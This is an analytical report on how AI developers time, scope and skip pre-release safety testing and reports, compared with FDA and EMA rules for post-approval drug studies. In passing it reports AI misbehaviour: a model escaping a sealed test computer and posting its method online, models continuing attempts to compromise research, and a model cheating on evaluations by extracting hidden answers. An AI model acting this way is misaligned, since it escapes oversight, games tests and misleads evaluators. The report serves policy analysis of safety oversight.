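OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o. Its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would consider the model unsafe to release. Without a report, outsiders don't know whether GPT-4.1's risks exceed that level. Under OpenAI's reading, a developer can release a series of increasingly capable models without reporting on any of them, as long as a stronger model is available each time. A drug sponsor generally can't skip a required study just because a better drug exists.

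OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini within a day of their release in April 2025, and one for GPT-5 on the day it launched that summer. Same-day reports are therefore feasible for major models, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources. It is less clear why the report for Deep Research took three weeks.

Also in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its safety framework so that it would no longer assess models before release for persuasion, meaning their ability to talk people into harmful actions or false beliefs. Some governance experts praised the company for being open about how it makes decisions, while the changes alarmed others. The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their approach as long as they explain the changes publicly. A developer can drop an evaluation from its voluntary framework without the kind of approval a drug sponsor needs from FDA to drop a required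 study.

### Missing reports, thin reports and outside access

Elon Musk's company xAI also signed the Seoul commitments. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and TIME reported at the end of August that xAI had not yet published a safety report for it. xAI took longer than Google and OpenAI, which had published at least something within about three weeks of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research.

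A report published on time can also contain almost no information. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 around the time it released the model in April 2025, and critics found the card about as short on detail as Google's first one. Meta said it had tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, but gave no figures. Meta would still have complied with a rule that only set a publication date.

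Promises of access for outside testers have also slipped. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The figure may overstate the failure, because a developer with no major release in those months would have had little to hand over. It is also hard to say when a developer became late, because there was no agreed date for the first test.

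### Counting what developers report

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared the model cards or technical reports for one model from each of seven companies. It recorded whether each company reported tests in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and deceptive or misaligned behavior. It also rated the level of detail, noted whether the results included figures, and counted the pages.

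| Company | Model | Areas reported, out of 4 | Pages on the most dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | 4 | 36 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 4 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 8 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2, without figures | 1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0 | None |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0 | No model card found |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | 0 | None |

All of these companies except DeepSeek were among the original Seoul signatories. Of these six signatories, three reported on every area, one reported on two areas but gave no results, and two reported on none. These counts don't quite measure compliance, because the Seoul promises cover only frontier models and the comparison doesn't establish whether each model was one. Companies may also withhold details that would help an attacker.

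The comparison measures what companies published but not when they published it. Google gets credit for all four areas because the institute used the longer card, but the result doesn't show that this card came out 34 days after the model. FDA's annual count of overdue studies likewise doesn't show when a report that has been submitted arrived late.

Measuring how often safety reports and tests are finished on time would require a list of every major release in a given period, including the ones nobody complained about. For each release, the list would need the dates when the public got access, when each evaluation ended, and when the developer published the results. It would also have to include models that a developer had declared out of scope, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, or a developer could improve its score by promising less. Journalists can find the release and publication dates, but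 only the developers and their testers know when the evaluations ended.

### Promises and outcomes

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Short card after 22 days, dangerous capability results after 34 | Press criticism, letter from 60 parliamentarians |
| Google: dangerous capability report "coming soon" (April 16, 2025) | None | Published 12 days later | None |
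| Google: technical report after the full release | No date | Published in June 2025 | None |
| Google: explain the role of outside testers | None | Partly explained after five months | Press criticism, letter from 60 parliamentarians |
| Google: publish a safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | Published in May 2024 | None needed |
| OpenAI: safety report for Deep Research | None | Published after 22 days | Press criticism |
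| OpenAI: safety reports for frontier models, as applied to GPT-4.1 | None | OpenAI said the model wasn't covered and planned no report | Press criticism |
| OpenAI: safety report for o3 and o4-mini | None | Published within a day of release | None needed |
| xAI: safety report for Grok 4 | None | Not published by late August 2025 | Press criticism |
| Four developers: access for governments before release | None | Three had not given the UK institute access by late April 2024 | Press criticism |

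The table can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their promises. Journalists and campaigners chose most of these cases because something had gone wrong, and a report that comes out on time rarely makes the news. PauseAI's UK director told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too, and had focused on Google because its subsidiary DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is based in London. The cases also end in August 2025, and developers may have become more or less punctual since then.

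## Testing one version and releasing another

A safety report that comes out on release day can still describe a version of the model that users never get. Developers often keep training until shortly before release, while outside testers need days or weeks, so they may test an earlier checkpoint. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and the newer one completed a simulated cyberattack that the older one had not finished.

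### Why testers get an early version

METR, a nonprofit, often serves as an outside tester of what AI models can do without human help. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff set up access to the model, learn how it behaves, and try it on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Then they run it six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. Those runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need fixing, and reviewers then have to check for runs in which the model cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

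A developer that wanted METR to test the finished model would have to delay its release while the tests ran, so handing over a checkpoint during training is easier. Safeguards also tend to come late, because a filter has to work with the finished model, so early testers may not see them in their final form.

In February 2025, OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release that summer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists more of these times from system cards and testers' reports, including eight days for SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test an early Mythos Preview. According to METR (2026), however, OpenAI provided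 the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

| Model and date | Tester | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release | Earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Pre-release, from July 10 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Pre-release, from November 4 |
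| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR | Limited window in March | Early version |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version |

Testers can avoid the problem by waiting until a model is released. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two DeepSeek models that METR evaluated without the company's involvement. METR does such tests after release, so it can examine the version people are using but can no longer influence the decision to release it.

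### What can change after the test

More training can make a model safer as well as more capable. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed test computer. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. All of the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, which lacked what Anthropic calls some of its most effective training changes. Someone who tested only an early checkpoint would have judged the final model's behavior too harshly.

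*Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reports a related test of how often the model continued an attempt to compromise research. An earlier checkpoint did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, still more than double the 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

The choice of tools can matter as much as training. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own scaffold, but estimated less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that the Codex scaffold suits a different kind of work.

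A model can also do more if it has longer to reason, which developers measure in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. A user who gives a model more tokens can therefore get more from it than its testers did, even if the developer never changes the weights.

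Safeguards limit what users can get from a model without necessarily reducing its capabilities. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that both answered 70 to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When they rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. They argue that developers should report tests without safeguards, which measure the danger if an attacker gets past them, as well as tests with safeguards, which measure how hard it is to do so. They found that most companies reported only one kind.

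### The two Mythos Preview results

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The network has no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves computers that control industrial equipment.

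In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI noted that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, so the rise from three successes to six may not reflect a real difference between the checkpoints. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. That would be expensive, because it allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

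The "Cooling Tower" results strengthen the case. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports 0 out of 10 for every other model on that simulation, apparently including the earlier checkpoint. A difference of zero versus three is also weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time. But if the checkpoints were equally good at both simulations, their combined results would differ this much only about 7% of the time. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably better, though it's unclear by how much.

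Other tests support this. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead. Epoch's benchmarks include AISI's simulations, so its results aren't fully independent evidence.

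A model can also score zero on a test and still be able to do the task. One that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker can try more than ten times.

Anthropic's system card reports that outside partners tested an "early snapshot" of the model, which failed a simulation of an industrial system. The card doesn't name the partners, but the description matches "Cooling Tower". Anthropic wrote that the size of the model's improvement "is bounded by" that failure within the token limit. The newer checkpoint then completed "Cooling Tower", so if this was the same simulation, that bound held only for the early version. Elsewhere in the same part of the card, Anthropic was more cautious, calling the outside results a lower bound and expecting higher scores with more tokens.

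AISI doesn't say which checkpoint Anthropic released, but Epoch AI identifies the stronger one as the version Anthropic gave to selected partners on April 7. If so, the partners had the stronger model from the start, while AISI's only public results until May were for the weaker one. Epoch thinks this mix-up helped cause a public argument over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, which also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI didn't mention in its April post that the model had more than one checkpoint.

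### What developers and testers disclose

Anthropic is fairly clear about its own tests of Mythos Preview, which used the final snapshot with safeguards in place unless the card says otherwise. It is vaguer about outside tests, where it mentions an "early snapshot" without giving a date or saying what changed afterwards. It does acknowledge that a test of the model's ability to do AI research was "severely time constrained", which limited how many experiments the model could run.

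The card's sections on outside testing of cyberattacks and AI research don't mention plans to repeat those tests on the final model. AISI's May results partly filled that gap for cyberattacks. METR lists its measurement as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". It added that entry on May 8, a month after partners got the model, and had no separate entry for the later version at the time.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* warned that exact scores for the model in production "may vary slightly" because of factors such as system updates and the model's final parameters. The warning doesn't commit OpenAI to measuring how much the production model's scores differ from the published ones.

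Public promises to retest a final version are hard to find. The closest was Google's promise to test Gemini 2.5 Pro more often, but it concerned future revisions and had no dates, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether Google kept it.

Testing the final checkpoint doesn't guarantee a usable result either. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded the runs with cheating (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours). It didn't consider any of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI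 had supplied.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

Testers can lose access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In 2025, Anthropic had said it gave government researchers systems at several stages of development. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with the more widely available Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks some of the work that vetted users can do with Mythos. METR did test for AI research ability this time, and Anthropic says the findings were consistent with its own assessment of low risk, but that testing can't replace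 AISI's cyber tests.

### When an earlier result may stand for a later version

Developers can't repeat every test after every change, so they need some rule for reusing results. Under its safety framework, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. For its own decisions, it tests several snapshots and considers both the release candidates and the trend during training, which an outside tester with a single early snapshot can't see.

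METR relied on an earlier result more explicitly when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model automate AI research or survive independently of human control, so it checked whether the new model was a small improvement. The time horizon had risen from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and METR saw no risky change in the model's design, tools or training incentives. Some of this rested on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified, including one that training hadn't pushed the model to hide its reasoning.

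METR also allowed for further progress by projecting the trend forward on pessimistic assumptions, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering. The conclusion covered only six months and assumed no sudden breakthrough. Before the six months were over, METR had tested the early Mythos Preview, and The Decoder gives METR's estimate as at least 16 hours. That was another company's model, so the result doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI, but METR was right to limit how long its conclusion applied.

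The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer that signs it skip some of the usual work, including independent outside evaluation, if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different risks and know of no change in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmark tests, apart from a negligible margin.

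The protection such a rule gives depends on how many test runs the developer does. With AISI's ten attempts per checkpoint on "The Last Ones", a developer could truthfully say that 3 and 6 successes aren't significantly different, even though the same results would fit a newer version that succeeds twice as often. A developer that wants to reuse an old result should have to run enough attempts to rule out a dangerous increase, because otherwise it could pass more easily by testing less.

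### The case for testing early

Early testing gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. Anthropic says it adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times with the bad behavior of earlier versions in mind. Ticong reports that government testers' findings also led Anthropic to change its safeguards. If testers first see a model two days before release, the company can do little about a problem except delay the launch.

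Anthropic's experience suggests that the length of a test can matter more than testing the right version. Anthropic reviewed the first usable version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. The review found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own. The most worrying behavior appeared only during the wider internal use, partly because it was rare and tended to occur in long sessions. Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed the review on an even earlier snapshot.

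Defenders of early testing can also say that late changes are usually small. OpenAI's phrase "vary slightly" implies this, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives it some support because it scored about the same as GPT-5, though it was a new model. Mythos Preview is the obvious counterexample. Its first early version went into internal use on February 24, six weeks before the release. If Epoch is right about which version partners received, the model's cyber abilities probably improved considerably within roughly those six weeks.

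One counterexample can't show how often late changes matter. Outside testers rarely publish results for two checkpoints of the same model, and they may be more likely to do so when the second result is surprising. Developers that test several checkpoints could find out how often late changes matter from their own records.

A developer that tests an early version can still repeat a few tests on the final one. The most useful tests to repeat are those the early version failed, if the developer is relying on those failures as evidence of safety. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant another ten attempts at "Cooling Tower" before April 7. A limited preview can also give the developer time to repeat tests. OpenAI says it put GPT-5.6 and its safeguards through its most extensive evaluation period yet before making the model generally available. Such a preview protects people only if it is actually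 limited, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was not.

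## When the model is replaced before the test is done

A developer may intend to test the version it released but replace it before the test is finished. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5 to leave ChatGPT 174 days after release. Drug sponsors get far longer. Their studies in children are due 5.6 years after approval on average, and the drug is usually still on sale then.

### How long a model lasts

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was seven weeks, in a count that runs to about June 2026.

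Losing the lead to a rival doesn't take a model out of use. Its users are affected more when the developer brings out its own successor, and when it switches the old model off. OpenAI does the switching off in two stages. A model first leaves ChatGPT, and later leaves the API, the service through which other companies' programs send it requests. This table counts the days from release to each event for OpenAI's main general models, leaving out small and specialized ones:

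| Model | Released | Next main model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 97 days | 190 days | 491 days |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 29 days | 119 days | 505 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 84 days | 183 days | No date set |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 49 days | Unclear | No date set |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 77 days | 174 days | No date set |
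| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 75 days | 167 days | No date set |

The release and API dates come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained list of software lifetimes. The ChatGPT dates come from notices and news reports, including OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* for GPT-5.1, Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) for GPT-5.2, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol is due to leave ChatGPT on December 23, 2026.

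OpenAI seems to have removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT as planned. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gave the date as October 14 and said developers would keep the model through the API. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* covered GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 but no longer mentioned GPT-5.5. Developers still had it on December 1, when TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) listed it among the models with no shutdown date.

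Nobody can be sure on release day how long a model will stay available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back because some subscribers wanted more time with it. In January OpenAI (2026) set a new retirement date of February 13. TechRadar reports that the company has since told users it will generally retire models "two generations back", so if it releases models faster, each one will spend less time in ChatGPT.

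Other developers' models also last longer in the API than GPT-5.5 did in ChatGPT. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) gives a tentative retirement date of November 30, 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months after its release. Google planned to start answering requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on December 1, so a program could keep requesting a model with a published safety report and get answers from a different one. A model with downloadable weights has no end date, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

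### How much of a model's life a late result misses

If a model is in use for L days and its test result arrives on day d, people use it without that result for d/L of its life. GPT-5.5 was in ChatGPT for 174 days. A result on day 35, about as late as Google's dangerous capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have come after 20% of that time. A result on day 120 would have come after 69% and left 54 days to act on it. The share was similar for Makena, whose sponsor announced the trial result after 66% of the drug's 12 years on the market.

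Counting days understates exposure if people use a model most when it is new. Suppose 80% of all use happens in the 77 days before the successor comes out and the other 20% in the remaining 97 days, evenly within each period. (The 80% is invented.) Then:

| Result arrives | Share of days already past | Share of use already past |
|---|---|---|
| Day 35 | 20% | 36% |
| Day 120 | 69% | 89% |

There is some reason to expect this pattern. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model, so many people changed models without choosing to. *Model Release Notes* described the older models that OpenAI was retiring in May 2026 as having "limited usage". But OpenAI hasn't published daily usage figures for each model. The pattern could also be the reverse for API customers, who may need months to build a product around a model. And use is only a rough guide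 to risk, since a single capable attacker could matter more than a million ordinary users.

The percentage of a model's life that a late test misses also depends on which end date is used. GPT-5 is due to spend 491 days in the API, so a result on day 120 would miss 24% of its life there, compared with 63% of its 190 days in ChatGPT. For a model with downloadable weights, the percentage keeps shrinking towards zero as time passes, however late the test was, so records of late tests should also give the delay in days.

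### Tests that the next model overtook

GPT-5.1's successor came out after 29 days, the shortest such gap in the table. A report on GPT-5.1 that took 34 days, as Google's did, would have come out after the successor.

METR avoided this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on November 19, 2025, because METR got access 15 days before the release. GPT-5.2 came out 22 days after the release. METR's tests usually take at least one to two weeks, so a two-week test started on release day would have ended only eight days before GPT-5.2 came out.

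Google published its full technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, after the production release of a newer version. Epoch AI lists this June version separately. Until the report came out, people who had started with the March version had only the shorter model cards.

xAI's record is worse. The Future of Life Institute found no model card for Grok 3 in its 2025 comparison. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 of that year, so any report on Grok 3 after that date would have come too late for the period when it was xAI's newest model.

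None of these is a clear case of a developer promising a particular test for a particular model and then dropping it because a successor had arrived. Such cases may well be rare, but they are also hard to find because developers seldom promise a named test by a date. Without that promise, an outsider can't tell an abandoned test from one that nobody planned. METR's list of measured models had an entry for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview and none for the later one, but METR hadn't promised to measure both, so the missing entry isn't a broken commitment.

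On OpenAI's reading of its commitments, it never promised a safety report for GPT-4.1. The company declined to publish one because o3 and o4-mini were stronger. Epoch AI also rates them higher, at 147.1 and 146.5 against 137.5 for GPT-4.1. But OpenAI shut down o4-mini in the API on October 23, 2026, and o3 is due to follow on December 11, while GPT-4.1 is due to stay until January 14, 2027, 21 months after its release. A developer that skips a model's safety report because stronger models exist can therefore still be offering that model after it has withdrawn the stronger ones.

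### Studies that FDA excuses

Drug sponsors also lose the reason for a study when the product is withdrawn, and FDA can formally excuse them from completing it. Of the 172 requirements for conventional drugs (as opposed to biological products) that FDA closed in fiscal 2024, it excused 52 (30%) because the study was no longer feasible or the sponsor had withdrawn the drug. FDA counts these two reasons together, so the figures don't show how many of the 52 requirements involved withdrawn drugs. The 30% also covers only requirements closed in one year, so it isn't the chance that a new requirement will end this way.

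The parallel with AI is weaker than it looks, because a sponsor that withdraws a drug loses its sales, while an AI developer that retires a model usually moves the customers to the successor and frees computing power for it. Some users leave in protest, and TechRadar quotes one who planned to cancel a subscription over GPT-5.6, but the developer keeps most of the business. If retirement ended the duty to test, a developer could avoid any test due after six months just by following its normal release schedule, even without intending to.

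FDA also has to tell the sponsor in writing that the study is no longer required, and it publishes the yearly totals. By contrast, no one has to record it when an AI developer lets a test lapse.

By the standard the FDA applies to drugs, GPT-5.5 would not count as withdrawn, because it is no longer offered through one outlet but is still available through another.

### Whether to finish a test on an old model

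The best argument for dropping the test is that testers have limited time. METR needs one or two weeks of staff work to test each model, and spending that time on the model most people now use will probably protect more people than spending it on one about to be withdrawn. If the successor is more capable and shows no dangerous skill in the same test, the old model probably lacked it too. And if the old model has been withdrawn from every service, no result can change a decision about it.

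That last condition seldom holds, at least for the first year or so after the successor is released. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from the API, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster, and some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. Six months is plenty for a two-week test. For models labeled "preview", the notice may be as short as two weeks, so a developer that is slow to start testing could run out of time.

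We can also learn about the successor from a late result, though mostly when the result is alarming. Suppose a test finds that an old model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The successor is usually better at most things, so it can probably help too, unless the developer has trained the skill out of it or added safeguards. If the old model failed the task, we learn little about what the new one can do. Late results are therefore most useful when they are alarming, but nobody knows whether they will be before running the test.

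Older results matter for downloadable models too. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If a dangerous capability result for a closed model arrived 120 days after release, by about that time anyone could download a model of similar general ability, which no developer could withdraw. The lag varies, though. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still scored slightly below GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Two models with the same overall score may also differ a lot in virology or hacking, so the old result would be a reason to test the downloadable model but could not replace that test.

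Forecasts also depend on measurements of older models. METR used a trend across earlier models to project how capable models might be by April 2026, and each unmeasured model makes such a trend less certain.

On balance it seems right to finish the test if people can still use the model anywhere, and to drop it if they can't and the same test on its successor produced no alarming results. A developer that drops the test should say so publicly and explain why.

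### Passing the duty to the successor

Another option is to have the developer list its unfinished tests on release day, each with a due date. If it replaced the model before a test was due, it would have to run that test on the successor. FDA does something similar when it excuses a sponsor from a required study and issues a revised requirement, although in those cases the drug normally stays the same and the study changes.

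When a developer replaces a model before testing it, the original due date has to carry over to the new model along with the duty to test. Suppose OpenAI had been required to test each main model within 90 days of release, but each successor restarted the clock. Between the release of GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and that of GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, OpenAI replaced every main model within 84 days. No test would have come due in that time, so OpenAI could have complied without testing anything. If the original date had carried over, the first test would have been due on February 10, 2026, when GPT-5.2 was the current model.

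Someone also has to decide which model is the successor. OpenAI already names a recommended replacement for every model it removes from the API, and a rule could use that. But the replacement for GPT-4.1 is GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest models in its family, and a developer could make the test easier to pass by assigning the duty to a small model. The recommendations also change. In mid-November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol to users of GPT-5, and TecAdmin reports that by December 1 it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol. A safer rule would attach the duty to the most capable model the developer offers to the same customers.

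A model can also change while keeping its name, as when OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Under a rule that depends on names, a developer could make a large change, call it an update, and submit a test of the version from before the change, which is the same problem as with earlier checkpoints.

A test of the successor also doesn't show whether the old model, which some people still use, has the same problems. The developer should therefore have to do both tests while the old model remains in the API. That doubles the work when its testers are busiest, so it could reasonably ask to do a shorter test of the old model.

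The rule could even delay a safer model. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol protects teenagers better in conversations about topics such as disordered eating, according to TechRadar. If the company had to finish an outstanding test of an earlier model before releasing this one, teenagers would spend longer using the less protective model. An exception for safety improvements would avoid that delay, but the developer would need to show that the improvement outweighs the missing test, because almost every new model is safer than the last in some respect.

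## Consequences that take effect when a deadline passes

Almost every penalty FDA can impose on a company with a late study requires a decision by an official, and officials have rarely imposed one. An automatic consequence is a penalty or restriction that takes effect when a deadline passes, without a new decision by an official. For example, if a drug's approval expired on the day its trial results were due, the company would have to stop selling it unless somebody acted to keep it on the market. A late company would then be hurt by the official inaction that benefits it under a system of fines.

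An automatic consequence can still be too weak to matter. FDA must issue public letters about late children's studies, but these letters do little harm to a company.

### How an expiry date changes the incentive

In the earlier example of why companies delay, an invented drug earns $100 million a year, and its study costs $30 million and has a 30% chance of a result that ends sales. If the approval lapsed on the study's due date and returned only with a good result, a year's delay would cost the company $67 million on average, the same as a year's delay before approval. That is $70 million in lost profit minus $3 million in interest saved by paying for the study a year later.

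Expiry also protects patients when the company has too little incentive to finish its study. If the company thinks its drug has only a 10% chance of a good result, being a year late costs it just $7 million, so it may not finish. The drug still leaves the market when its approval expires, whereas a fined company could keep selling it.

All of this assumes that the company expects the regulator to enforce the date. Let w be the chance that the regulator extends the approval for another year. In the earlier model's notation, and leaving out any extra profit that a good result would bring:

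Gain from a year's delay = wV − (1 − p)V + rC = $100 million × w − $67 million

Delay costs the company $17 million if it has an even chance of an extension, but the company gains from delay if the chance is above 67%. FDA grants about 70% of requests for more time on children's studies. At that rate, the company would come out $3 million ahead by being late, so the expiry date would give it no financial reason to finish on time.

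The expiry date also has to be fairly close. Aduhelm's confirmatory trial was due nine years after approval, and an expiry date that far off would have done little to speed up the trial in the first few years.

### Europe's one-year authorisation

The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation is an approval with an expiry date. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) lets a company sell a medicine for one year at a time before its clinical data are complete. The medicine must address an unmet medical need, and its benefits must outweigh its risks on the existing data. The company must be likely to be able to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the medicine now must outweigh the risk posed by the missing data. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, a study of applications from 2021 to 2025, lists the same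 four conditions.

In return, the company accepts "specific obligations", usually trials, with due dates that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes. At least six months before the year runs out, the company must apply for renewal and report its progress. EMA's medicines committee then has 90 days to give its opinion on the renewal and on whether to change the obligations or their dates. The European Commission makes the final decision. The leaflet in the box must tell patients that the authorisation is conditional.

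The authorisation runs out automatically if the company doesn't apply for renewal, but any company that wants to keep selling will apply. A late trial doesn't end the authorisation. If the company applies in time, it keeps its authorisation until the European Commission decides, however late the trial is, and the committee can recommend a later date for the trial. The Commission chose this deliberately, so that medicines would leave the market only for reasons of public health. It may suspend or revoke the authorisation of a company that neglects its obligations, but it has to decide to do so, much like FDA.

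Companies still find the yearly review a burden. EFPIA (2015), the European drug industry's association, complained of the administrative effort it takes.

### Whether European studies finish on time

*Conditional marketing authorisation*, the European Medicines Agency's own report on the scheme's first ten years, gives a favorable account of the 30 authorisations granted by June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The European Commission hadn't revoked or suspended any. Of 83 obligations, 59 kept their original due dates and 11 were extended by more than a year. Companies submitted about a third of the results more than a month early.

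The longest extension was five years, for a study of the cancer drug Adcetris. The disease was rare, and, as with Makena, patients were even harder to recruit because the drug was already on sale for it. Some changes had happier causes, as when one trial of the breast cancer drug Tyverb ended early because the cancer was spreading to fewer patients' brains than planners had expected.

EMA seems to have judged punctuality mostly against the revised dates, whereas FDA usually uses the original ones. *Post-marketing requirements for cancer drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004-2014* (Mossialos, Naci and Swanepoel, 2022), an outside study, gives less favourable figures. It followed 200 requirements for at least five years. Companies had completed 60% and were late with 30%, while the other 10% were ongoing. They had completed about half of the new clinical studies on time. Even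 so, 39 of the 45 drugs with requirements had permanent authorisation after five years. These figures cover cancer drugs approved by any route, so they don't isolate the effect of a one-year authorisation.

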